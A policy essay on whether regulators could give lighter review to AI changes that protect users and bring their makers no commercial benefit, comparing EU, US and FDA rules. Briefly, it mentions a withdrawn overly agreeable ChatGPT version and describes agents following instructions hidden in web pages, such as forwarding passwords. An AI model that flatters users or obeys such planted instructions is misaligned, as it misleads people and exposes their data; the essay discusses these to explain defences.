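# Verifying that a protective change to an AI system brings no commercial benefit

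## Why a rule might favour purely protective changes

Companies keep changing AI systems after release, and regulators must decide which changes need a new review. One idea is to review a change less strictly if it only protects people and brings the company no money. This works only if someone can verify that the company makes no money from the change.

An invented chat service, the example assistant, has 100 million monthly users, 5% of whom pay $20 a month, for a total of $1.2 billion a year. Its maker adds a feature that detects users in crisis, such as someone writing about suicide, and changes the assistant's replies to them. The company tells the regulator that the feature exists only to protect those users, and asks to skip the review that an ordinary new feature would get. The regulator can read the code and test the replies, but can't tell from either whether the feature also wins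 subscribers or keeps existing ones from leaving. The company has a reason to deny that it does, whether or not it does.

### Protective changes and lighter treatment

A protective change is a change to an AI system that its maker says is meant to reduce harm. The definition relies on the maker's word because a regulator often has little else to go on when the change is filed. These changes differ widely in how they work. A company might retrain the model, which alters the numbers that determine its outputs and can shift its behaviour on subjects far from the one the company meant to address. It might leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks certain requests. It might also check users' ages, limit how long anyone can chat in a day, or patch a security hole in its servers. A regulator can inspect a filter or a usage limit fairly easily, but has to take much more on trust with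 retraining because it can change almost anything the model does.

Lighter treatment can mean a shorter form or a faster queue, or it can go further and let the company release the change without new approval. Where the law caps something, such as the computing power a company may use for training, the relief could be an exemption from the cap. A carve-out is a rule that gives a class of changes any relief of this kind. Regulators of medical devices and connected products already have carve-outs for some changes made only for safety or security.

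Commercial benefit means any rise in a company's usage, revenue or profit that the change causes, now or later, in this product or another. Suppose the example assistant takes $100 million in the month before the crisis feature arrives and $103 million in a month half a year later. Some or all of the extra $3 million might have come anyway. To find the commercial benefit, the regulator needs to know the counterfactual, which is what usage and revenue would have been without the change. If revenue would have reached $102.5 million regardless, the feature brings in $500,000 a month. If it would have reached $104 million, the feature costs the company $1 million a month, even though revenue has risen. The counterfactual has to be estimated because nobody can observe it.

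### Delay and relabelling

The first argument for a carve-out is that review delays protective changes. If one in a thousand of the example assistant's users is in crisis in any given month, each month of review leaves 100,000 people in crisis with the old replies. Delay can be worse for a security hole, since attackers may already know about it. A company that must file papers for every fix will also save its fixes up and release them together, or decide that a small one is not worth the trouble.

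The delay has some benefit, because a protective change can itself do harm. If the crisis detector wrongly flags 1% of the users who are not in crisis, it will interrupt about a million ordinary conversations a month, ten for every person who needed help. A change can also cause harm through other systems that rely on the one being changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose series on the Act had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. Other systems use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the scoring system then improves its accuracy for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the ward system may perform worse even though nobody has changed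 it.

Good intentions are a weak ground for skipping review, so a rule might also require that the change bring the company no commercial benefit. A company that gains nothing from a change has less reason to misdescribe it. Also, a change that pays for itself will often happen without relief from review, in which case the regulator has given up some scrutiny and the public has gained nothing in return.

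A user in crisis is no worse off if the company also gains subscribers, and a rule that denies relief to every profitable safety feature will discourage the features that companies are most willing to build. This objection is right about the value of the change, but it does not change the company's incentive to relabel commercial changes as protective.

That incentive can be large. Suppose the maker of the example assistant has built a memory feature, which lets the assistant recall earlier conversations, and expects it to raise subscriptions by 1%. That is 50,000 more people paying $240 each, or $12 million a year. If ordinary review takes three months and the carve-out takes none, filing the feature as protective is worth about $3 million. The company could do this without lying. An assistant that remembers a user's history can notice when that user's mood darkens, so the company could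 choose that description over other true ones to get a faster review. It could also put the memory feature and the crisis detector into one release and file the whole release as protective. A change that reduces harm and also brings its maker a commercial benefit is a dual-benefit change, and a carve-out for purely protective changes has to exclude it even though it does protect people.

### What AI law asks about a change in late 2026

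No AI law appears to make lighter treatment depend on the absence of commercial benefit, so the question is how such a rule could work. Existing laws and bills sort changes by other properties, mainly risk and whether the company planned the change in advance.

In the European Union the central concept is substantial modification, a change large enough that the product must be assessed again. Article 3(23) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines it as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The Act's *Recital 128* (2024), part of its explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It excludes changes that result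 from a system continuing to learn after sale, provided that the company determined those changes beforehand and the original assessment covered them.

This test does not depend on revenue or on whether the change is for better or worse. A retraining run that makes a hiring system fairer may still affect its compliance and so require a new assessment, while a lucrative update that the provider included in its original plan may need none. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to draw the first assessment. In one of its examples, an employer retrains its applicant-ranking system on the last twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, an employer adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings menu without changing any code. Either change could alter the system's risks, and it is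 uncertain whether either counts as substantial.

As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still working on its guidelines about substantial modification. EU legislators had reached political agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI but had not formally adopted it. This amending law would move compliance with the high-risk rules to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. Those rules would mostly not apply to the example assistant, because they cover systems such as those used in hiring or medicine, and a general chat service has no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. They might apply if its maker marketed the crisis feature as a medical product, since that would change the assistant's intended purpose.

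The EU has a separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, and it comes closer to rewarding safety. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on that code and shows how a developer might apply it. The developer runs a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and again whenever the model's capabilities or tendencies materially change. It also repeats the assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" for each identified systemic risk, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The developer also does not have to give independent outside evaluators access to such a model.

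This relief depends on a comparison of risks, so a safer model could qualify for it even if it doubled its maker's revenue. But the relief does little for the protective change itself. Retraining a model to behave better is an attempt to change its tendencies, and if the change is material, METR's template calls for the full assessment even if the new behaviour is an improvement.

### Bills before the US Congress

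American proposals have moved quickly towards controlling AI models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills pending at the start of December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

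An exemption would be most valuable under these two bills. It would let a change reach users sooner if every release needs approval, and let a company do work it otherwise could not if the law limits growth or computing power. Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for protective changes in either bill, but the SAFE AI Act at least is still open to amendment. When its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

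The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan has revised it since the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That version defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. The developer must publish a report before or at deployment. Neither the definition nor the reporting duty exempts a change because it protects people.

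The crisis feature would probably fall outside that definition anyway. The bill reserves "catastrophic risk" for events such as a cyberattack or a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and changing replies to distressed users is unlikely to require an assessment of that risk. Two details of the July text bear on relabelling. The regulator would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial, so it could add an exemption by regulation, without a vote in Congress. Each large developer would also describe in its own safety framework how it decides whether a model contains a substantial modification, so the company would make the first classification itself.

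The Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft from June 2026, gave similar weight to published safety frameworks. Its duties largely mirrored those in recent state laws on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Reserving computing power for safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addresses the relabelling problem most directly, in the context of research. It suggests slowing AI development by dividing up each company's computing power. For example, at least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would then have a strong incentive to disguise capabilities work as safety research, because using one percentage point of their computing power this way would increase their capabilities effort by a fifth.

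Even honest companies would do safety research that also advances capabilities. In modelling the policy, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety share would yield as much capabilities progress as another 5% of computing power, which doubles the amount the rule meant to allow. It expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find the two very hard to tell apart, partly because the company knows much more about the work.

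The proposal avoids having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research by requiring companies to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code of everything they run on the safety share. A company that did capabilities research there would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. The requirement could start at 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities research, and rise once it seemed to be working. But companies would keep their production code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to the systems people use.

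Publication would do less to remove the commercial benefit of the example assistant's crisis detector. Competitors could copy the detector, but subscribers who had already joined because the service seemed safer might well stay.

The AI Futures Project is wary of exemptions in general. Another option in the same proposal would allow companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to game. It also considers outside audits a competitive alternative to publication. Auditors would confirm that the reserved computing power went to safety research and estimate what the company stood to gain by building any capabilities insights into its main models. The regulator would then adjust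 the required share according to the size of those gains. These gains would come through better models and not directly through subscriptions, but the auditors, much like the example assistant's regulator, would have to estimate what protective work is worth to the company that does it.

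## Rules that exempt changes made only for safety or security

Some rules exempt protective changes from review without requiring anyone to estimate what the changes are worth to the company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for certain security fixes to medical devices, and EU law does it for security updates to connected products. Whether a change qualifies depends mostly on what it does to the product, although both use words like "solely" and "sole purpose", which suggest a test of motive.

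### Software changes to medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notice in which the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker must file a new 510(k), and wait for clearance, before selling a version with a major change in intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this standard into a series of questions. The guidance isn't binding, and the maker answers the questions itself.

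The first question is whether the maker made the change "solely to strengthen cybersecurity" and whether the change has any other impact on the software or device. If security was the only reason and the change has no other impact, the maker usually just keeps its written reasoning on file and releases the change. If the maker learns of an incidental effect, even an unintended one, it must go on to the remaining questions.

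In one of the FDA's examples, a maker finds a vulnerability during its regular security checks and removes it. In another, a maker encrypts a device's configuration file, asks remote users for an extra passcode and logs them out after a period of inactivity. Both changes are exempt because each maker's own analysis found no other impact. A hospital might prefer to buy the device with encryption, but the maker doesn't have to consider that.

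The next question exempts changes made solely to return a device to the specification that the FDA cleared. In two of the examples, a laboratory analyser wrongly merges new records with old ones, and the maker wants only to stop this. In one, the cause is a coding error. The maker fixes it by adding columns to a table, and the change probably needs no submission. In the other, the cause is a badly worded requirement. The maker rewrites the requirement and adds a separate database. Because this alters the design specification, the maker must continue to the questions about risk.

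The later questions deal with significant harm, meaning death, permanent impairment or injury that needs professional treatment. The maker asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of such harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, and whether the change requires a new or modified safeguard. The maker also asks whether the change could significantly affect the device's clinical performance.

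These questions cover improvements as well as deteriorations. A maker that changes a device to make it significantly safer will probably need a new 510(k) for that reason alone. The FDA gives the example of an infusion pump whose maker replaces a single alarm for a blocked line with two, so that the user knows whether the blockage is upstream or downstream of the pump. This change should help patients, but it needs a submission because the alarm guards against serious harm and the new version has to work.

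Changes with an obvious commercial motive can be easier to make under FDA rules. A laboratory instrument that processes samples 5% faster is more attractive to buyers, but if the extra speed comes from moving samples into position more quickly, its maker can probably document the change without a submission. A 20% gain that comes from shortening the chemical reaction needs a submission because it might worsen the test results. In another example, a maker removes a measurement from a brain monitor after a marketing survey finds that customers don't use it. The FDA then considers only whether the removal adds or alters a risk, and finds that it doesn't.

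The guidance includes a change with both commercial and safety benefits. The maker of a radiology system starts printing patients' details on every page because customers prefer it, which also reduces the risk of mixing up pages. The FDA imposes only light requirements on the change because the pages already had enough information to control that risk. It would presumably have made the same decision if customers had not wanted the change.

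A maker could try to avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. To prevent this, the FDA wants makers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, and to compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared. Suppose a maker raises the pressure at which a pump's alarm sounds by 1% in each of ten updates. Each step may look insignificant, but at the tenth update the maker has to assess the total rise of about 10%. The same method would suit an AI company that retrains its model every few weeks.

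If only one change in a batch needs clearance, the maker can release the others immediately, as long as they work independently of it. The maker must keep records of its changes, and FDA investigators can ask to see them. This gives makers a reason to be careful, but an investigator may not check the records until long after patients have started using the new version.

If these rules applied to the example assistant, its maker could patch a flaw in the login system and put a note on file, but the crisis detector would need a submission because it is meant to reduce a known risk of death. An AI exemption that covered the detector would therefore go well beyond what the FDA allows.

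For devices that use AI, the FDA also reduces delay by authorising planned changes in advance. Under its final guidance of August 2025, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. A similar plan for the example assistant might allow monthly retraining of the crisis detector if each version catches at least 95% of the crisis conversations in a fixed test and wrongly flags no more than 1% of the others. The regulator would not need to ask why the company retrained the detector in any particular month. But a plan can't help with a danger that nobody foresaw, and it can cover profitable improvements as easily as unprofitable ones.

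### Security updates to connected products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Makers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how it treats security updates in practice.

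The Act covers a phone app that users install but generally not a service that they reach only through a web browser, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's account of the European Commission's guidance. The same update to the example assistant could therefore be subject to the Act for people who use the app but not for those who use a browser.

Like the AI Act, the EU Cyber Resilience Act centers on substantial modification, which here means a change that affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters its intended purpose. The law treats a substantially modified product as a new one, which must go through a conformity assessment again. The maker doesn't have to repeat tests on the parts the change doesn't affect, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

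Under recital 39 of the Act, a security update is not a substantial modification if it aims to reduce cybersecurity risk and does not change the intended purpose. It can modify functions or performance "for the sole purpose of decreasing the level of cybersecurity risk". The FDA's first question is stricter, because a change fails it by having any other impact on the device. For example, the assistant's maker could switch off file uploads to close a security hole, and the recital would still apply.

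The Commission's guidance on the Act, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but cyberresilienceact.eu expects national authorities to treat it as their reference point (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). The guidance gives motive little weight. A security update is exempt if it keeps the intended purpose and adds no new cybersecurity risks, "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin). But an update can be substantial despite its security objective. Addleshaw Goddard mentions updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces that outsiders can reach, in ways the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee.

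An update can avoid reassessment even if it has no protective purpose. Recital 39 also lists minor changes that are generally not substantial, including new icons and new languages in the user interface. Adding a language could bring the example assistant millions of users, but that doesn't affect how the Act classifies the change.

The Act also requires makers to provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that users can get a fix without accepting new features. Makers must normally provide these updates for free, with an exception for some products made to order for businesses. The requirement to provide updates for free prevents makers from selling the fix, though a secure product may still keep customers who would otherwise have left.

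Combining updates does not change their classification, so a new feature that amounts to a substantial modification remains one when the maker ships it with a security patch. The company therefore could not make the assistant's memory feature count as protective by filing it with the crisis detector as a single release. Separate releases would also make commercial effects easier to measure, because a rise in subscriptions after a combined release could come from either part. Separation is harder when the company retrains a model, because the same training run may make the assistant both safer and more appealing, and there may be no way to deliver one improvement without the other.

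The crisis detector itself would be a new feature rather than a security update, because the European Union's Act covers cybersecurity, while other laws cover other dangers. If it alerted an outside crisis line whenever a user seemed suicidal, it would create a new flow of very sensitive data, which could make it a substantial modification unless the maker had already assessed the risk.

Marketing can affect the classification because the Act defines intended purpose partly by the maker's promotional and sales materials, as the Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* explain. If the company began advertising the assistant as a place to turn in a crisis, an authority could use the advertisements as evidence that the intended purpose had changed. Authorities can also request internal documents they need to assess a product's design, development, production or handling of vulnerabilities. A subscription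 forecast would not obviously fall into any of those categories.

Whether the Act covers a product depends partly on whether the product is commercial. A free product can count as commercial if its maker uses it to sell other services, or if people can use it only by handing over personal data that the maker uses for more than keeping the software secure and compatible with other systems. But once the Act covers a product, the revenue from a change doesn't affect whether the change counts as substantial. Orrick adds that makers must assess cybersecurity risks against the legal standard, whatever their commercial strategy or costs.

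The Commission also reduced the burden on a company whose update does count as substantial. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had worried that one security update could bring an entire older product under the Act. The final guidance requires only the modified part to comply (*European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*). This weakens the incentive to mislabel an update. An AI regulator could likewise review only what a change affects, where it can isolate the effects.

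### Five possible tests

To make an exemption depend on commercial benefit, a regulator would need different wording from either the FDA's or the EU's. It could require that safety or security be the company's sole purpose in making the change or, less strictly, its main purpose. Or it could set a limit on the commercial result, such as no effect, an effect below a stated margin, or no net gain after costs.

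The tests can disagree even when the facts are clear. Suppose the example assistant's crisis detector costs $2 million a year to run and keeps 2,500 subscribers who would otherwise have left, and who bring in $600,000 a year. The safety team proposed it, but according to a memo written before the launch, it should also reassure parents who pay for the service. The memory feature brings in its $12 million a year and costs $3 million. The product team built it to raise subscriptions, but the company filed it as protective.

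| Test | What must be true | Crisis detector | Memory feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | The company had no reason except protection | Fails because of the memo | Fails |
| Main purpose | Protection was the most important reason | Passes | Fails |
| No effect | Usage, revenue and profit did not rise at all | Fails | Fails |
| Effect below a margin | The gain is under 0.1% of revenue, or $1.2 million | Passes | Fails |
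| No net gain | The change costs at least as much as it brings in | Passes, losing $1.4 million | Fails, gaining $9 million |

The sole-purpose test is the easiest to state and perhaps the easiest to evade. The crisis detector fails because someone recorded a commercial purpose in a memo. Without that record it would probably pass, and the memory feature might too if the product team also kept its commercial purpose out of writing. The result also depends little on how much money the company makes. A feature can pass even if it unexpectedly doubles revenue, and it fails if the company hoped to gain a few subscribers from it, even if none sign up.

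A main-purpose test makes it easier to exempt a safety feature when the company has noticed its commercial benefits, as most companies will. US air-pollution rules have used a similar idea, exempting equipment whose primary function is to reduce emissions. But a company's motives are hard to rank, because the safety team, the product team and the chief executive may all have supported the same feature for different reasons. A regulator could ask whether the company would have gone ahead if it had expected no extra revenue. If a detector loses $1.4 million a year, that is fairly convincing evidence that the company would have, provided that it expected to lose money when it made the decision.

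The no-effect test doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it is too strict to be useful. Almost any visible change will win or keep at least one customer. Even if a change had no effect, the company couldn't prove it, because every estimate of what would have happened without the change has some error.

Setting a margin, the largest commercial effect that still counts as none, solves part of this problem. The regulator has to choose the size of the margin, and that choice can decide whether a change qualifies for the exemption. At 0.01% of revenue, or $120,000, the crisis detector would not qualify. A percentage also favours large companies, since at 0.1% a company with $100 billion in revenue could gain $100 million from a change and still qualify.

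The no-net-gain test accounts for the cost of protection. But a company could make a profitable change look unprofitable by assigning it a large share of server and staff costs. The test also provides little information about usage. A feature that loses money this year might still attract users whom the company expects to charge later.

All three tests of commercial results also have a timing problem. A regulator can look at a company's reasons when the company files the change, but the effect on subscriptions appears only after release. If the regulator waits for that evidence, it loses the speed that justified the exemption. It would have to either accept a forecast or let the company release the change provisionally, then order a full review if the commercial gain turned out to be too large.

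The FDA's first question avoids this problem. It combines a sole-purpose test with a no-effect test, but the second test concerns effects on the device. The maker can measure those before release, whereas it cannot determine in a laboratory how many customers will stay because of a change. The word "significantly" in the underlying regulation also allows for minor effects on safety and effectiveness.

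### Whether profit should count against a change

One argument for making commercial benefit a condition concerns what the public gets in return for lighter review:

1. Lighter review has a cost, because the regulator will miss some harmful changes.
2. The cost is worth paying only for protective changes that companies would not otherwise make.
3. Companies will make profitable changes anyway.

Profitable changes should therefore go through ordinary review. Premise 2 requires additionality, meaning that nobody would have taken the action without the reward or exemption on offer. Additionality is also a standard requirement for carbon offsets.

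The third premise is usually true, though a small profit may not be enough to get a change made promptly. The assistant's engineers might put off a safety feature that would earn $100,000 a year in order to finish a memory feature that will earn $9 million. The second premise is much weaker, because an exemption affects when a change happens as well as whether it does. Releasing the detector sooner helps just as many people in crisis whether it makes or loses money.

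A better argument is that profit may reveal a disguised product upgrade:

1. The company knows more than the regulator about what a change is for and what it will earn.
2. A company has little reason to disguise an upgrade that brings no commercial benefit.
3. So a profitable change that the company files as protective is more likely to be a disguised upgrade than an unprofitable one.
4. The regulator can't reliably recognise disguised upgrades by inspecting them.

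On this view the regulator should exclude profitable changes from the exemption, even though some of them are genuinely protective. Whether that is sensible depends on how many changes of each kind make money. Suppose companies file 100 changes as protective, of which 20 are disguised upgrades and 80 are genuine. All of the upgrades make money, and so do half of the genuine changes. A profitable change then has a one in three chance of being an upgrade, compared with one in five for all the changes filed. Excluding the profitable changes would catch all 20 upgrades but would also send 40 genuine changes to slower review. If only a tenth of the genuine changes made money, just 8 would go to slower review, and the rule would be much easier to justify.

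The main objection to a profit condition is that it disadvantages companies whose interests align with safety. Two companies might add identical crisis detectors. One sells subscriptions and gains customers because parents trust it more. The other sells advertising and loses revenue because distressed users follow a link to a helpline and spend less time on the service. The subscription company must wait for review while the advertising company can go ahead, although the risks are the same. The subscription company also has more reason to keep its detector working well, since the advertising company would make more money by quietly weakening its own.

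The condition could also encourage companies to do things that help them qualify for the exemption without making anyone safer. A company might avoid telling users about a safety feature so that the feature attracts no new customers, or it might stop measuring the feature's effect on subscriptions.

Supporters of the condition can fairly reply that ordinary review hardly punishes the company, which keeps whatever it earns once the regulator approves the change. In the memo example, a three-month delay costs the maker of the crisis detector $150,000 in lost subscriptions but saves it $500,000 in running costs. The delay still harms users, who keep getting the old replies even if the company can afford to wait.

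For a change like the crisis detector, then, profit seems a better reason for close scrutiny than for refusing lighter review. A regulator can test how the detector behaves, release it provisionally and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The case for a strict condition is stronger when the exemption lifts a cap on computing power or on the growth of capabilities. Such an exemption is valuable in itself, and a company that has used the extra computing power to learn how to build a better model keeps that knowledge after the regulator withdraws the exemption.

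## How a safety change can bring in users and money

In the earlier example, the crisis detector earns $600,000 a year by keeping subscribers who would otherwise have left. Protective changes can also bring in money later, or from sources other than subscriptions. A regulator that tracked subscriptions for a few months after release would miss much of this money.

### Better answers

Training on human feedback began partly as safety research and became one of the main reasons people wanted to use chatbots. In the standard method, people repeatedly pick the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, a language model that often failed to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT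 model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who paid to use its models, and later that year it trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

The raters rewarded harmlessness, but much of what they rewarded was usefulness. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that training on people's preferences about tasks can amount to making models more intelligent in general, "as users prefer smarter models". They worried similarly about truthfulness, which they divided into accuracy, calibration (being confident only as often as one is right) and honesty. Greater accuracy clearly makes a model more capable, so they advised researchers who wanted a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

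Suppose the maker of the example assistant wants it to make fewer false statements about medicines. The maker could teach the model more pharmacology. Users would then get better answers, and some would subscribe. Or the maker could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, and some users may leave for a competitor that sounds more certain. The two changes might remove the same number of false statements but have opposite effects on revenue. Testing the model's general abilities would help distinguish them, although safety and capability scores often rise together.

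User feedback can also make a product less safe. In 2025, users in a test liked a more agreeable version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI soon had to withdraw it.

Better answers increase usage within weeks and subscriptions within months, and the gain is part of the changed product's ordinary revenue. A company that trains on its users' preferences would have trouble claiming that it didn't expect users to like the result.

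### Products that need a safeguard

A safeguard sometimes earns nothing itself but lets the company sell something else. Age prediction in ChatGPT could have worked this way. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a version of ChatGPT that would "treat adult users like adults". Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) recounts that better tools for separating adults from minors would let the company relax some restrictions and offer erotica to verified adults. In December 2025 another OpenAI executive, Fidji Simo, said she expected this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026.

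OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026, as Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. If the system estimates that an account belongs to someone under 18, ChatGPT limits sensitive content on that account. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

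In March OpenAI postponed adult mode to work on intelligence, personality and personalisation, although a spokesman quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company still believed in the principle. AllMind AI's *Your ChatGPT conversations could get spicy but not graphic*, a summary of press coverage, also attributes the delay to age prediction, which had classed about 12% of under-18s as adults. It adds that management saw erotica as a possible source of growth and revenue, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence of what managers thought. Later in March OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Adult mode had still not arrived by September, when the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar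 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it had no launch date.

A regulator judging age prediction in January would have found no revenue from adult mode, so adult mode would not have caused age prediction to fail a test of commercial results. Age prediction might well have failed a sole-purpose test, because Altman had publicly linked the age tools to a new product three months earlier. Neither result seems quite right. Age prediction gave OpenAI the option to launch adult mode later, and an option is worth money before anyone uses it. If the example assistant's maker had a 30% chance of launching an adult service that would earn $50 million a year, an age check that made the launch possible would be worth up to $15 million a year on average. If the company then cancelled the launch, most of that value would disappear, even though the age check had not changed.

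The same thing can happen with agents, AI systems that browse, shop or handle email for the user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message, such as an order to forward the user's passwords, and a badly defended agent may follow them. Few people would give such an agent their payment card, and few employers would let it into their files. Suppose the example assistant's maker adds a defence against these attacks in March, and in September launches a shopping agent that takes 2% of $500 million in annual purchases. The accounts will list $10 million in shopping revenue, with none of it credited to the defence.

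A safeguard against misuse can determine whether a company releases a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections against helping people make weapons such as biological ones, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough for its own safety policy to require them. If Anthropic would otherwise not have released the model, a counterfactual comparison counts all of the model's revenue as the commercial benefit of those protections, which is an odd result. The benefit was only one month's revenue if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model a month later with a different safeguard. The regulator would need to know which alternative was realistic.

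Gains of this kind may appear months or years after the protective change, and in another product's accounts. The company will often have foreseen them, because planning a product launch involves listing what must be ready first, and that list can include the protective change.

### Trust from parents and businesses

A parent who pays for a family's subscription may care more about how the service treats a fourteen-year-old than about how well it writes code. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, new in August 2026, might reassure such parents. Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, judged from early impressions that it was unlikely to make a meaningful difference. Even if he is right, the feature could win over families, because most parents will hear about it without testing the replies. Trust depends on what customers believe about a safeguard, so a weak one with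 a good reputation could bring in more money than a strong one that customers don't notice.

Character.AI runs a service where people chat with AI characters. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company marketed the service as harmless and promised that children's safety was a "top priority", while its chatbots held sexual conversations with minors. If a company advertises a safeguard to attract customers, it will struggle to argue that it didn't expect the safeguard to attract any.

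The effect on sales to business customers can be large and slow to appear. Suppose a school district wants 20,000 accounts at $10 a month and will consider only services that detect users in crisis. Adding a detector would make the example assistant eligible for this contract, worth $2.4 million a year, which is twice the margin of 0.1% of revenue used earlier. The district might take a year to decide, and the money would appear under sales to institutions. An insurer might also charge the company less once the detector is in place, and that saving would appear under costs. The sales team would probably have foreseen the contract if customers had been asking for the feature, but the company may never learn why a particular parent subscribed.

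### Lower legal and running costs

A safety change can raise profit by cutting costs, even if revenue stays the same. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and scores them to guide human reviewers. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in early tests with partner companies, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. At that rate, a partner that used to send 100,000 images a month to its reviewers would send 52,000. If each review costs 50 cents, the partner would save $24,000 a month, and its reviewers would see far fewer innocent images.

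The tool lowers review costs immediately. OpenAI is giving it to selected partners for free, so the partners save the money and OpenAI's own accounts may show only an expense. Developers routinely measure false alarms before they release a classifier, so they can predict this gain better than most other gains.

Legal savings are harder to see because they come from lawsuits that never happen. If the crisis detector cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million judgment from 2% to 1%, it saves $1 million a year on average, but the accounts would show no saving in most years. A fall in the company's insurance premium or in the money it sets aside for claims might reveal part of the saving. The company's lawyers may well have estimated the saving in advance, but legal advice is often confidential even from regulators.

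When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, several families were suing it and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it along with other chatbot companies. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits. Child safety advocates praised the move, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), but any legal benefit was limited. Kentucky sued about six weeks after the limits took effect. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes how a coalition of state attorneys general complained in October 2026 that users could get around the limits and that a buyer of the company could remove them.

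### Information about users

To protect minors, a company has to work out which users are minors, and that information may have other uses. Character.AI initially estimated users' ages from the kinds of characters they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. It also planned to use Persona's software. Advertisers also want to know customers' ages, and Character.AI had started showing advertisements in its app in mid-2025.

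The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company tracks usage by age group and uses declared ages and the content of chats for analytics, personalisation and "monetization". The allegation is about the company's data collection in general, so it doesn't show that the company made money from the new age checks. The limits might have reduced advertising revenue, since EMARKETER expected them to affect advertisers' access to a young audience with high spending potential.

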